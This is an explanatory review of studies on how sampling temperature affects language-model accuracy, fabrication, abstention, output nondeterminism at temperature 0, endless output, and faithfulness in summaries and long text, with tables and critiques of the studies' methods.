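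Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*, tested 12 open models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, asking each question three times. They found that the temperature at which performance changes sharply, which they called the "mutation temperature", is higher for larger models. The tests covered causal reasoning, creativity, learning from examples in the prompt, following instructions, translation and summarization. None of them measured recall of facts.

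The pattern was clearest for following instructions, where performance hardly changed between 0 and 1. It then dropped at these temperatures:

| Model size | Parameters | Temperature of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1–4 billion | 1.0–1.3 |
| Medium | 6–13 billion | 1.3–1.6 |
| Large | 40–80 billion | 1.6–1.9 |

Larger models may leave wider gaps between good and bad tokens, which would raise the temperature at which they collapse, but Li and colleagues did not measure this. The thresholds also depend on top-p sampling, which all the main tests used with p = 0.9. This setting removes the nonsensical tokens in the example above as long as they hold less than 10% of the probability. Without it, the same models would probably have failed at lower temperatures.

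The effect varied greatly by task. Translation declined most at high temperatures, while medium and large models did slightly better on causal reasoning at 1.3 than at lower temperatures. Li and colleagues also tested three models at temperatures up to 4.0, but they describe the result inconsistently. In one passage they report no evidence of a specific mutation temperature in large models, and in the conclusion they place it above 2.0.

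### Facts that a model already gets right

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, found much larger losses on factual questions. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three standard question sets, SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The models had to answer from memory in at most five tokens.

For each model and question set, Fastowski and colleagues first collected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at T = 0. They then asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose for all five models, and the two Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases.

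Renze and Guven found that temperature had no significant effect on accuracy up to 1.0, but that accuracy collapsed by 1.6. Fastowski and colleagues incorrectly say that Renze and Guven found no significant effect between 0.0 and 1.6, and present their own result as a contradiction. In both experiments, high temperatures reduced accuracy.

At temperatures below 1, the choice of questions can explain the difference. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On half of them, it assigns 80% probability to the right answer. On the other half, it assigns 20% to the right answer and 80% to a wrong one. Greedy decoding gets 50 questions right. Sampling at T = 1 also gets 50 right on average, 40 from the first half and 10 from the second.

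A test on all 100 questions would find no effect of temperature, while a test on only the 50 that greedy decoding got right would find that accuracy fell from 100% to 80%. Fastowski and colleagues ran the second kind of test, in which accuracy starts at 100% by design and can only fall. Their result is not an estimate of how temperature affects accuracy in ordinary use, where nobody knows beforehand which questions the model will get right.

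Their design does measure how much heat a correct answer can withstand. They define the breaking temperature, t_b, as the lowest tested temperature at which fewer than half of the ten answers are right. They combine it with H, the average entropy of the model's token probabilities while it gives the original answer. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when ten tokens are equally probable. The formula is

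f = (1 − H)^d × (t_b + 1) − H / (t_b + 1)

and the final Factual Robustness Score is (f + 1) / (f + 2), which keeps it between 0 and 1. The number d sets how heavily the score penalizes uncertainty. With d = 1, an answer with an entropy of 0.1 that breaks at T = 1 has f = 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 / 2 = 1.75 and a score of 2.75 / 3.75, or 0.73. If it breaks at T = 2 instead, the score is 0.79.

Answers that never break within the tested range receive a score of 1, which has a large effect on the averages. With d = 1, the average score was 0.76 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.935 for Qwen2.5-14B. An answer that breaks at 2.0 or earlier can score at most 0.8, so at least two thirds of Qwen's answers must never have broken. Qwen therefore still gave the right answer at least half the time at T = 2 for most of the facts it recalled at T = 0.

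As temperature rose, numbers were the most likely answers to stay correct, and names of people were the least likely. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that a number such as a year takes fewer tokens than a name, which leaves fewer chances to sample a wrong token. Entropy correlated only loosely with the temperature at which an answer became wrong, averaging −0.48 for most of the models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini.

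### Medical diagnosis and data extraction

A medical experiment shows both sides of the effect on individual questions. In *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o four emergency cases from a training course for doctors and asked for three possible diagnoses, the most likely first. At each of five temperatures from 0 to 1, they ran each case 250 times with the physical examination findings and 250 times without them, for a total of 10,000 responses.

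With the examination findings, the model put the right diagnosis first in every run at T = 0 and in 89.4% of runs at T = 1. Without them, the results depended on the case. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the right diagnosis came first:

| Case | Examination findings | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Myxedema coma (severe lack of thyroid hormone) | Yes | 100 | 100 | 98.4 |
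| Cryptococcal meningitis (a fungal infection) | Yes | 100 | 99.6 | 88.8 |
| Ascending cholangitis (a bile duct infection) | Yes | 100 | 94.0 | 70.4 |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | No | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cryptococcal meningitis | No | 100 | 97.6 | 82.8 |
| Myxedema coma | No | 0 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| Ascending cholangitis | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the examination findings, myxedema coma was on the list in all 250 runs at T = 0 but never came first. At T = 1, it came first in 9.2% of runs but was missing from the list in 17%. Cholangitis never appeared at any temperature without the findings. Across the four cases without findings, average accuracy was 50% at T = 0 and 48% at T = 1, so the advantage of a low temperature nearly disappeared.

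Jarrett and colleagues conclude that low temperatures may be preferable in clinical use. Their 250 repetitions reduce sampling noise enough to make the percentages for each case precise, but the study covers only four cases, which the course editors chose because each leads to a single clear diagnosis. More cases would be needed to show whether the result holds for medicine in general.

In *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, Windisch, Dennstädt and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on different medical tasks and over a wider range, at nine temperatures from 0 to 2. The models classified 900 medical journal abstracts by whether they reported a randomized trial and whether they concerned cancer. They also extracted the number of participants from the abstracts of 996 randomized trial reports.

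At first sight, GPT-4o was just as accurate at T = 2 as at T = 0. Its accuracy on the cancer label stayed at about 98% throughout, and its participant numbers even became slightly more accurate. However, Windisch and colleagues calculated these figures only from responses in the correct format, and the share of such responses fell. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all abstracts with a usable and correct response:

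| GPT-4o | T = 0 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer label: correct format | 100% | 93.3% |
| Cancer label: accuracy among those | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Cancer label: correct among all abstracts | 98.3% | 91.9% |
| Participants: usable number | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Participants: within 1% of the truth among those | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| Participants: within 1% among all abstracts | 92.9% | 85.0% |

On both tasks, the share of usable and correct responses fell by 6 to 8 points. Windisch and colleagues suggest that difficult abstracts, where the model has to work out a number not stated in the text, are more likely to trigger gibberish. The remaining responses would then come from easier abstracts, which would explain the apparent improvement. Some failed responses began with the right answer and then continued in random fragments of several languages, so part of the loss came from the model not stopping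 after it had answered.

Up to T = 1.5, both models returned a usable response for at least 98.7% of abstracts, and accuracy was nearly constant. This task gives the model the answer, or the figures needed to work it out, so the model probably assigns the right token a much higher probability than any other. Accuracy might not hold steady over the same range on questions that a model has to answer from memory.

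### Tests that count abstentions

SimpleQA counts wrong answers and abstentions separately, but few published experiments appear to do this across a range of temperatures. There is therefore little direct evidence for or against the claim that a low temperature reduces fabrication on short factual questions.

*Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination* (Kabakuş, 2026) tested three small models, Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi-3 Mini, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One of the prompts told the models to say "I don't know" when unsure. The choice of instructions had a significant effect on accuracy, while temperature had a comparatively minor one.

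Kabakuş scored answers by how closely their words or meaning matched a reference answer. The highest average word-overlap score was only 0.19 out of 1. Such a score can be low for a correct answer that is worded differently, and it does not distinguish making up an answer from declining to give one. His results support the view that prompts matter more than temperature for these models, but they don't show how often the models fabricate answers.

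*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) recorded how often models answered "Unknown" at six temperatures from 0 to 2. Only two of the models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, ran on services that applied the temperature setting. The other models gave the same distribution of answers at T = 0 and T = 2. A researcher who did not check whether the setting was applied could wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect.

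When Olmo sampled from its whole vocabulary at T = 2, none of its responses contained a final answer, so sampling was restricted to the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Counting those responses as abstentions would have made the model look more cautious at a high temperature, when its text had become incoherent. The trial-report experiment had a milder version of this problem. The models were instructed to return "null" if an abstract gave no number, but "null" was scored in the same category as gibberish.

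### Why a temperature of 0 still gives different answers

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, yet a model can give different answers to the same question at T = 0. In the emergency experiment, if all 250 lists for a case had been identical, they would have contained only three different diagnoses. GPT-4o produced an average of 4.5 per case at T = 0, even after Jarrett and colleagues merged diagnoses that meant the same thing.

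A report by an AI company, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces this variation to rounding. It arises in four steps:

1. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,010.
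2. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is.
3. The software divides long sums among the parts of a chip in different ways for different batch sizes. This changes the order of the additions and therefore shifts the logits slightly.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one ranks first. Greedy decoding then picks a different token, and the rest of the text can change with it.

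Users see variation because the server processes their requests in batches with other people's, and they cannot control what others send at the same moment. A server that receives exactly the same batch gives the same output. For language models, the lab rejects the common explanation that output varies because chips work on many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. When it repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

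The blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* describes a lab's test in which 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts. All the texts matched for the first 102 tokens. An answer of a few words would therefore have been the same every time in that test, but long texts contain many points where two tokens may be nearly tied.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of chips or the type of chip can change responses even under greedy decoding. Models that reason before answering are especially sensitive to these changes, because small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different lines of reasoning and affect accuracy.

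Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, proposed expressing this variation as a single number, the background temperature. It is the temperature at which an ideal system, free of rounding effects, would vary as much as the real one does at 0. To estimate it, they asked GPT-4.1 nano each of 200 TruthfulQA questions 100 times at T = 0 and recorded how often it gave its most common answer to each question. They then looked for the temperature at which a small model on a stable local system produced the most similar pattern.

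The closest match was 0.05 with one reference model and 0.10 with another, for an average of 0.075. With 30 questions each, the estimates were 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4, which gave identical answers every time. These numbers are rough, since the results from the two reference models differed by a factor of two. Messina and Scotta also limited answers to 32 tokens, and longer answers would have had more opportunities to diverge.

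A background temperature of 0.075 matters only when the top tokens are nearly tied. If two tokens have probabilities of 55% and 45% at T = 1, the softmax formula gives the second one a 6% chance at T = 0.075. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, that chance falls to 0.4%. But the effects of near ties can add up over an exam. Messina and Scotta cite Atil and colleagues (2025), who found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs with the same input under settings meant to be deterministic.

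Comparing one run at T = 0 with one run at T = 1 can be misleading. Suppose that at T = 1, a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 questions right in a 100-question exam. Two runs at that temperature will typically differ by about 3 points, which is as large as many reported effects of temperature. Repeating the exam at each setting shows how much of a difference is noise.

Software can remove the variation at T = 0 by adding numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, though this slows the model down. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that the lab's version of this fix produced the same text on every run, while the time for one task rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version for SGLang, a program for running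 language models, with an average slowdown of 34%.

The SGLang version also lets users fix the seed, the starting number for the random draws, so sampling is repeatable even at temperatures above 0. Users of such software no longer need a low temperature to get the same answer each time.

The difference between repeatability and correctness is clearest in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models for psychiatric diagnoses of invented patients at T = 0.1. To check that choice of temperature, they gave 192 of the descriptions to eight models at both T = 0 and T = 0.1, and the diagnoses agreed in 97.5% of the 1,536 pairs. Half of the descriptions were clear cases of anorexia, on which the models almost never varied, so agreement on the ambiguous half was probably closer to 95%. Without a second run at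 T = 0, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from temperature and how much from numerical rounding.

The check measured whether the diagnoses agreed between temperature settings, not whether they were right. In the main experiment, ten models read ambiguous patient descriptions that differed only in details such as race, gender and income. They diagnosed major depression in 25% of cases with White patients and 62% of cases with Black patients, at a temperature low enough to give nearly the same diagnoses on every run.

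## Questions about supplied documents at different temperatures

Many companies use language models to answer questions about their own contracts, reports and records. The model has to find the answer in the documents, or abstain if they do not contain one. A temperature of 0 seems to help slightly with finding answers, but it has no clear effect on fabrication. With very long documents, a temperature of 0 also makes some models more likely to produce output that never ends.

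### A test that starts with the answers

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this task. Roig tested 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. All 35 answered questions about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also worked with 128,000 tokens, and 11 with 200,000. Roig ran every setup eight times, and the models processed 172 billion tokens in total.

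Unlike most experiments on short answers, this one scored invented answers separately. That requires knowing for certain what the documents leave out, so Roig created the facts before the documents. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, had introduced the method, called RIKER, which works in four steps:

1. A program fills a database with invented people, companies, rents, dates and other facts.
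2. Templates turn these facts into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same invented sales agent can appear in all three, as in a real company's files.
3. The program writes questions and looks up or calculates their answers in the database.
4. A model reads all the documents together with a question, and the program compares its response with the stored answer.

No language model writes the documents or grades the responses. The people and companies do not exist, so a model cannot know the answers from its training.

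Some questions, such as "What is the monthly rent?", concern a single document. Others, such as how many leases a certain landlord has, require several. Probe questions have no answer in the documents. They concern a lease between parties who appear nowhere, or the pet deposit in a lease with no clause on pets. The names in them come from the same pool as the other names, so they look plausible. The only correct response is "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent. The fabrication rate is the share of probe questions that a model gets wrong.

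Roig works for Kamiwaza, a company near Denver that sells software for running AI models on a business's own data, according to GeekWire. The company benefits if businesses believe that models need careful testing, but it has no obvious reason to favor one temperature over another. Roig discloses that AI drafted most of the paper's text and made its tables, and that human researchers then checked them. A few figures are still inconsistent. For example, GLM 4.5's fabrication rate at its most accurate setting is 1.88% in one table and 1.29% in another.

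### Does a temperature of 0 increase fabrication?

Roig counted how often each temperature gave the best result across 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware. For fabrication, the best result is the lowest rate.

| Measure | T = 0 best | A higher temperature best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Accuracy on questions about one document | 42 | 48 |
| Accuracy on questions about several documents | 51 | 39 |
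| Fabrication rate | 42 | 48 |

Roig concludes from these counts that a temperature of 0 can "increase hallucination rates for the majority of models". The counts do not support this, because they compare one temperature with the best of three others. If temperature had no effect, each of the four temperatures would have the lowest fabrication rate about a quarter of the time, so T = 0 would have the lowest rate in 22 or 23 of the 90 combinations and a higher temperature would in the other 67 or 68. T = 0 actually had the lowest rate in 42 combinations.

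However, a quarter may be too low a benchmark. Eight runs at T = 0 mostly repeat the same answers, so averaging them cancels out less luck than averaging eight varied runs. This makes the average at T = 0 more likely to be the best or the worst of the four. If all eight runs were identical and the results followed a normal distribution, T = 0 would come first by luck about 39% of the time, or in 35 combinations. The actual count of 42 is still higher, so if anything it slightly favours T = 0.

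That difference is also weak evidence. The 90 combinations come from only 35 models, many of which appear at several text lengths or on several kinds of chip, so a model that happens to do well at T = 0 can count several times. The result also depends on how ties are counted. On one type of chip, for example, DeepSeek V3.1 had the same fabrication rate, 14.38%, at 0, 0.4 and 0.7.

The evidence is stronger for overall accuracy. T = 0 came first in 54 combinations, well above both 23 and 35, so a temperature of 0 probably improves accuracy on this task.

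The improvement is small. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points of overall accuracy, and at 200,000 tokens most gaps were below 2 points. These gaps include cases where T = 0 was the worst setting, so the typical advantage of T = 0 must be smaller than 2 points, although Roig later describes the gap as a 2-point advantage for T = 0.

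The paper also reports each model's fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens under the setting with the highest overall accuracy, along with its lowest fabrication rate at any setting. The median difference is 0.2 percentage points, and 14 of the 35 models show no difference. The largest difference is for Llama 3.1 70B, whose rate drops from 53.0% to 49.5%. For most models, then, choosing the temperature to minimize fabrication instead of to maximize overall accuracy would have reduced fabrication very little.

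Differences of a point or two can also arise by chance. Roig ran Qwen3 235B at T = 0 on two servers with the same type of chip, and its fabrication rate was 24.0% on one and 21.6% on the other. Temperature may have a real effect in some models, but the direction varies. DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate rose gradually with temperature on one type of chip, from 6.4% at T = 0 to 8.4% at T = 1, which is the opposite of the trend expected from Roig's conclusion.

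### Differences between models and text lengths

The choice of model made far more difference than the temperature. At 32,000 tokens, overall accuracy ranged from 24.8% for Llama 3.2 1B to 97.4% for GLM 4.5. Fabrication rates varied even more, from 1.2% to 78.3% at each model's best setting, with a median of about 25%.

The ability to find facts in a document also turned out to be largely separate from the ability to resist inventing them. This table shows some of the models, each at its best setting for the measure in question:

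| Model | Accuracy on one document, 32,000 tokens | Fabrication, 32,000 | Fabrication, 128,000 | Fabrication, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% | 12.4% | not tested |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.8% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% | 30.6% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

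GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B extracted facts from documents almost equally well. When asked for a fact that did not exist, GLM 4.5 Air invented one in 3% of cases and Llama 3.1 70B in half.

Size does not explain these differences. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the 70B model fabricated more often than the 8B model (40.0%), and the 405B model fabricated less often. Roig attributes the differences mainly to training, though the experiment did not vary training.

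Longer texts increased fabrication for most models, sometimes drastically. GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from 7% to almost 70%, and no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens. No temperature setting prevented this, since the table shows each model's results at its best temperature.

Newer models do better on the same kind of test. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) reports results for 91 models, from a project by Kamiwaza and the testing firm Signal65. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning on, reached overall accuracy of 99.1% at 32,000 tokens and 95.6% at 200,000. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 88.7% to 97.9%, a gain several times the typical effect of temperature in Roig's experiment. Long texts were still difficult for most models, and only three of the 54 that worked with 200,000 tokens scored above 95%.

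### Output that never ends

The clearest effect of temperature in Roig's experiment was on responses that never finished. A model can start repeating itself and continue until the software stops it at the maximum length. Roig counted the responses that reached this limit. The percentages for six of the ten most affected combinations were:

| Model | Text length in tokens | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
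|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 200,000 | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 | 4.80 | 4.21 | 3.00 | 1.82 |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32,000 | 3.23 | 1.65 | 1.18 | 0.20 |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

For GLM 4.7, endless output was about 50 times as common at T = 0 as at T = 1. All ten combinations had a lower rate at T = 1 than at T = 0, and in eight the rate fell with every increase in temperature. Roig selected these ten because the effect was large, so they overstate its typical size. But the direction was the same for nearly every model that had the problem, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

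Roig attributes the endless output to greedy decoding having no random draws to break a repeating pattern once it becomes the most probable continuation. Long texts seem to make such patterns more likely, since most models produced almost no endless output at 32,000 tokens.

Even a low failure rate can matter. GLM 4.7 failed to finish 0.29% of its responses at T = 0 with 128,000 tokens of documents. Roig calculates that a service with 1,000 users, each asking ten questions a working day, would see about 640 such failures a month.

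Roig suggests a moderate temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise, but in the median of the ten combinations, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.4 removed less than a quarter of the endless responses, while raising it to 1 removed about 90%. For short documents, where endless output is rare, there is little reason to give up the small gain in accuracy at T = 0.

Endless output may also distort the comparison of fabrication rates. Those rates include every error on a probe question, so a response that repeats itself until the software cuts it off could count as a fabrication even if it contains no invented fact. This would make T = 0 look worse on long texts than it is.

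### Questions about real and altered articles

In a smaller experiment, accuracy also declined slightly as temperature rose. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) gave models the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, with 12 questions about each. They also made ten versions of each introduction with invented names, dates and numbers. Comparing results on the original and altered texts shows how much a model benefits from already knowing the subject.

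Most of the experiment used greedy decoding. To check whether that affected the result, Tighidet and colleagues repeated it with two models at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, with three runs at each. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Articles | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Real | 69.67 | 69.42 | 68.81 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Altered | 66.48 | 66.02 | 65.33 |
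| Qwen3.5-27B | Real | 91.67 | 91.61 | 91.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Altered | 88.78 | 88.69 | 88.06 |

Accuracy fell at each step in all four rows, but by no more than 1.2 points between T = 0 and T = 1. The four declines are not independent, because the same two models answered closely related questions. They are still easier to interpret than Roig's counts, because each temperature has its own score, rather than T = 0 being compared with the best of several others.

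A third of the questions have no answer in the article, and the correct response to them is "Cannot be determined". The temperature results combine these questions with the rest, so they do not show whether a higher temperature led to more fabrication.

Replacing familiar facts in the articles with invented ones reduced accuracy by about 3 points at every temperature. On questions that required reasoning, only 1–3% of the wrong answers about altered articles matched the original fact, which suggests that few of these errors came from facts learned in training. This may limit the benefit of context-aware decoding, a method that favours the supplied text over such facts.

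### Faithfulness in summaries

A summary gives a model many more chances to depart from its source than a short answer does. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, found a much larger effect of decoding here, using BART, a summarization model with 406 million parameters that is tiny by current standards. They compared greedy decoding, beam search that kept ten partial texts, and top-p sampling with p = 0.9. Human raters judged 200 summaries per method on each of two sets of news articles, and rated these percentages free of factual errors:

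| Articles | Greedy | Beam search | Top-p sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 92.5% | 98.0% | 81.5% |
| XSum | 45.0% | 43.5% | 32.0% |

The share of faithful summaries was 11 to 13 points lower with sampling than with greedy decoding, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For this model and task, the advice to reduce randomness was correct.

The evidence that beam search produces the most faithful summaries is weaker. Most of Wan and colleagues' automatic measures favoured it, but their human raters found it better than greedy decoding only on CNN/DM. On XSum, it produced three fewer faithful summaries out of 200 than greedy decoding did. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) repeats the common claim that beam search is the most faithful, citing Wan and colleagues among others.

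XSum also shows that decoding can do little when a model has learned to add unsupported details. More than 70% of the human-written summaries in that set contain information not in the article, and BART learned from them. Even with greedy decoding, more than half of its summaries contained an error. The ten summaries that beam search found often included a better one. When Wan and colleagues picked one of the ten using automatic measures of faithfulness, the share without errors rose from 43.5% to 49.5%.

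Current models appear much less sensitive to moderate sampling. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models. The sources included long Chinese texts, scientific papers, news and European laws. For 120 of the documents, they varied the temperature and asked raters to score each summary for faithfulness. The human summary beat the models' summaries in 68% of comparisons at T = 0 and in 69% at both T = 0.3 and T = 0.7.

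These results do not contradict the older ones. Sampling at T = 0.7 keeps closer to the most probable tokens than BART's sampling did, and the models are far more capable. The scores are also relative, so they show that the models stayed about equally far behind people, but not how many errors the summaries contained. Some services ignore the temperature setting, as the earlier test of abstentions found, and this would also keep scores stable.

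The instructions mattered more than the temperature. Human summaries were judged more faithful than the models' in 68% of comparisons when the prompt gave detailed guidance, and in 74% when it was a single sentence. The figure fell to 65% when Liu and colleagues had the models list the main claims and their evidence before writing, and to 64% when the models checked a draft against the source and revised it.

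## Factual errors in long free-form text

The case for a low temperature is strongest for long texts such as biographies, because the small chance of an error in each name, date or number adds up over the whole text. With models from 2022, greedy decoding produced far fewer factual errors than sampling. Later tests found smaller and less consistent differences, and long answers still contain errors at a temperature of 0.

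### How small risks add up

Suppose a biography has 100 points where the model must choose a fact, and at each one it has a 1% chance of drawing a wrong token. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one such slip is

1 − (1 − e)^n

where e is the chance of a slip at each choice and n is the number of choices. With e = 1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Lowering the temperature reduces this chance quickly. The table assumes that at T = 1 the right token has a probability of 99% and a single wrong one has the other 1%:

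| | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slip at one choice | 1% | 0.14% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Chance of at least one slip in 100 | 63% | 13% | 1% | 0% |

A single wrong token can also lead to errors in the text that follows. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT complete pairs of sentences that began almost identically. Given the start of a sentence about where a "smaller" Roman numeral is placed, ChatGPT correctly continued that it goes before a larger one to indicate subtraction. When they changed "smaller" to "larger", ChatGPT again wrote "before", although the correct continuation was "after a smaller one". They present a handful of such cases and do not measure how common the problem is.

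The formula gives the chance that a text contains at least one error. That chance rises with length, but the expected share of false statements stays at 1%, so a study that reports only that share would not detect the increase.

The calculation also assumes that the right token always ranks first. If a wrong token ranks first, greedy decoding gets the fact wrong every time, as with short answers.

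### A large advantage for greedy decoding in 2022

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) compared greedy decoding with top-p sampling at p = 0.9 in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. They gave language models about 16,000 opening sentences to continue. Half were true (for example, that shortness of breath is a symptom of lung cancer) and half were false (for example, that drinking too much alcohol prevents cancer). The models had 126 million to 530 billion parameters and no post-training.

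Software compared the continuations with Wikipedia and calculated two measures:

- The named-entity error is the share of names, dates and similar items that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article.
- The entailment ratio is the share of continuations that follow from the best-matching Wikipedia sentences, according to a second model.

Both measures are strict, since a true statement counts against the model if the article does not mention it. On 200 continuations, they agreed well with an expert's judgement, with correlations of −0.77 and 0.81. But the expert was one of the researchers, and the correlations weakened to −0.46 and 0.47 when the measures were compared with a majority vote that included two paid annotators.

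The results after true opening sentences included these percentages:

| Parameters | Named-entity error, top-p | Named-entity error, greedy | Entailment, top-p | Entailment, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7 | 48.6 | 0.9 | 8.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4 | 39.9 | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6 | 28.1 | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| 530 billion | 33.3 | 20.9 | 11.8 | 31.9 |

Greedy decoding lowered the named-entity error by 12 to 15 points at every model size. The 8.3-billion-parameter model had a lower error with greedy decoding than a model 64 times its size with sampling. False opening sentences led to more errors, but the advantage of greedy decoding was similar.

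*REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) points out that Lee and colleagues' scoring program checks only the first sentence after the prompt. The experiment therefore shows how much random sampling can reduce factual accuracy within a single sentence, at least in models without post-training, but not how errors accumulate over a long text.

Greedy decoding also made the texts repetitive. The largest model's repetition rate was 16%, compared with 0.1% for sampling. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) still finds repetitive loops in newer open models.

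Greedy decoding also did not remove false associations that the model had learned. The largest model named Gayle Forman as the author of the novel behind the film *The Best of Me*, instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. It also fabricated the claim that the actor Samuel Witwer's father was a Lutheran minister.

### Less randomness towards the end of a sentence

Lee and colleagues proposed factual-nucleus sampling to get most of the accuracy of greedy decoding with less repetition. The method is based on the idea that randomness does little harm at the start of a sentence, where many words are acceptable. For example, "Samuel Witwer's father is" contains no error yet, but few continuations would make the sentence true.

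The method therefore lowers the p of top-p sampling as a sentence goes on. For the token at position t in the sentence, it uses

p_t = max(w, p × d^(t−1))

where p is the starting value, d is a decay factor below 1 and w is a lower limit. With p = 0.9, d = 0.9 and w = 0.3, the first token uses 0.9, the fifth uses 0.59 and the tenth uses 0.35. From the twelfth token on, the value stays at 0.3. After a full stop it returns to 0.9.

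The reset is important for variety. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, decay alone left a repetition rate of 31%, close to that of greedy decoding. Resetting p at each sentence cut the rate to 10%, and adding the lower limit cut it to 7%.

Lee and colleagues also tried further training on Wikipedia. Ordinary training had little effect on the errors, so they put each article's title in front of every sentence in it. Without the title, a sentence such as "He previously served as a U.S. senator" teaches the model little, because nothing identifies "he". They also trained the model to predict only the second half of each sentence, where a wrong word is more likely to make the sentence false.

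The table compares the effects of decoding and training, again in percentages after true opening sentences:

| Model | Decoding | Named-entity error | Entailment | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | Top-p | 52.4 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 1.3 billion | Greedy | 39.9 | 12.9 | 33.1 |
| 1.3 billion | Factual-nucleus | 42.1 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| 1.3 billion, trained further | Top-p | 31.6 | 7.6 | 1.4 |
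| 1.3 billion, trained further | Factual-nucleus | 23.6 | 17.4 | 14.4 |
| 530 billion | Top-p | 33.3 | 11.8 | 0.1 |
| 530 billion | Greedy | 20.9 | 31.9 | 15.9 |
| 530 billion, trained further | Top-p | 18.3 | 19.3 | 0.1 |
| 530 billion, trained further | Factual-nucleus | 14.5 | 25.5 | 0.2 |

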